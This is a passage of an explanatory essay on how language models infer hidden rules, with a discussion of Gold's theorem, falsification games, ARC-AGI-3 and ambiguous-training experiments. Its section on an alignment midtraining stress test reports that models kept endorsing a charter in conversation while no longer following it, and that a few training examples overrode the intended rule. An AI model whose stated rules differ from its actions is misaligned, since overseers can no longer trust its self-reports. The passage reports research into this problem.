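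The 95.8 per cent score does not show that models can overcome Gold's limit either, because the designers chose rules that people find natural and checked that people could solve the puzzles. A high score is good evidence that a model's preferences among simple visual rules resemble ours, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle an unusual rule.

### Games in which the model chooses its own tests

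In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and an experimenter told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only 6 people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 found it eventually. Participants tended to guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers increasing by two", and to test it with triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules.

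These guesses were too narrow, unlike the overly broad guesses that cause trouble in Gold's theorem, so a text would eventually include a triple that contradicts them. But a player who proposes only triples that fit the guess will hear "yes" every time. To discover the mistake, the player has to try a triple that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on this game, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each game starts with one triple that fits the rule and lasts up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model states a guess at the rule, proposes a triple and is told whether it fits. They chose starting triples that fit several rules. For instance, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "both positive and negative numbers" and "at least one multiple of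 3".

In the 80 test games, another language model judged whether any guess meant the same as the hidden rule. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that contradicted their own guesses tended to do better. The average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42 to 56 per cent when they received instructions adapted from research on people, such as to try a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some way.

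*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. The model sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has to find a broader one, such as "animal". On each of its 20 turns, it can test three new items or announce a guess. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75 per cent of 100 games, and the best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, in 41 per cent.

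A second copy of each model answered the player's questions and judged its guesses, so some of the feedback was wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of these answers and found that errors had no clear effect on success. Success depended far more on how the player tested its guesses.

The games had only five possible targets: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. A player who knew this could win every game by guessing each in turn, because a wrong guess did not end the game. The models had difficulty because their guesses came from a much larger class of rules, which included rules about spelling. In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a".

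In both experiments the model can test any case, which gives it access to negative examples. The failures therefore come from poor choices of test case or poor guesses, not from the lack of negative examples that Gold's theorem assumes.

Scores in such games also depend on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares their efficiency with that of people. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official settings, and 38.3 per cent on the same games when it can keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. The lower score therefore partly reflected what the model could remember. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2.

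Problems with misleading data remained hard for longer. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 leading models on 14 simulated scientific problems and found that they consistently failed to find the hidden causes. One of the main difficulties was selection bias, which also arises when a shop shows a model only its most typical refunds.

### Training on examples that fit two rules

A more direct way to study which rules a model tends to learn is to train it on examples that fit two rules, then test it on cases where the rules give different results. Several researchers have done this with the English question rule from the section on children. Simple questions such as "Will the man leave?" fit both the correct rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary.

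*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 small transformers that all learned such ambiguous examples perfectly. On sentences where the rules give different results, the models fell into two groups, one for each rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split among models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Even when 90 per cent of the data encouraged the main-clause rule, a few of the six-layer models moved the first auxiliary instead. So chance can determine which rule a model adopts when two fit the examples.

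These small models were not trained on the vast amounts of text from which large models could acquire human preferences. Varied examples can partly compensate for this. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models that could learn either an abstract rule or which symbols usually played which role, then tested them with the roles reversed. When each symbol always had the same role in training, models trained with 100 symbols failed, but those trained with a larger vocabulary passed.

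In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, including GLM-4.5-Air. The task was to choose one of five trading ships for a voyage, either by profit or by following a charter, a fictional set of seven rules. Before the main training, they trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always led to the same choice.

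On new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Both versions had learned from the same examples but had been trained on different text beforehand. This is strong evidence that earlier training can determine which rule a model learns when the examples fit more than one.

Baines and colleagues easily reversed the effect by replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the other rule. The first version then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. They regard this as a weakness, since a few bad examples can override the intended rule. For the learner, though, this is largely the correct response, because the 164 new examples contradict the original rule and all 8,192 fit the other one.

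After this change, the first version still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Asking a model which rule it is following may therefore produce a misleading answer, so it is safer to test the model on cases where the candidate rules differ.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Gold's problem. The documents described all seven of the charter's rules, but the training examples required only five, so the examples fitted both the full charter and a looser one without the other two rules. Describing a rule helped, but much less reliably than giving examples of it. GLM-4.5-Air learned the five rules fully but followed the other two only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a version that had not been given the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent.

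The training method also matters. Baines and colleagues again gave Gemma 4 models ambiguous cases, but trained them with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. Models that didn't reason step by step mostly chose profit, and having read about the charter now made little difference. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit.

### Positive examples alone or with labels

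The comparison most relevant to Gold's theorem would test the same model on the same rules, first with positive examples alone and then with labelled positive and negative examples. None of the experiments above does this, and possibly no published study of language models does. Hamdan and Yuret's work on wrong answers, described in the previous section, comes close, but their models answered science questions rather than inferring a hidden rule.

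Older programs give some idea of what to expect from language models. *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars* reports that ID3, a program that learns to sort items into categories, accepted every test sentence after training only on grammatical sentences. This was the broadest rule it could have inferred. *A Neural Model for Regular Grammar Induction* (2022) describes a neural network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a ratio chosen after trying several.

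However, a program with suitable preferences can learn a rule from positive examples alone. The learner in *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2022) searches for short programs that make the observed strings likely. It often found the right rule, such as "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's", from only 5 to 10 positive examples. Unlike ID3, it treats the absence of other strings as evidence.

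A language model might behave like either program, and an experiment could show which. One set of rules could be the shop's possible price limits, including no limit, where each rule allows everything that a stricter one does. In a second set, no rule would allow everything that another does. For each set, the model would be tested once with labeled examples and once with the same number of unlabeled ones. If the difficulty in Gold's theorem matters in practice, removing the labels should cause more additional errors in the first set than in the second, and most of those errors should be rules that allow too much.
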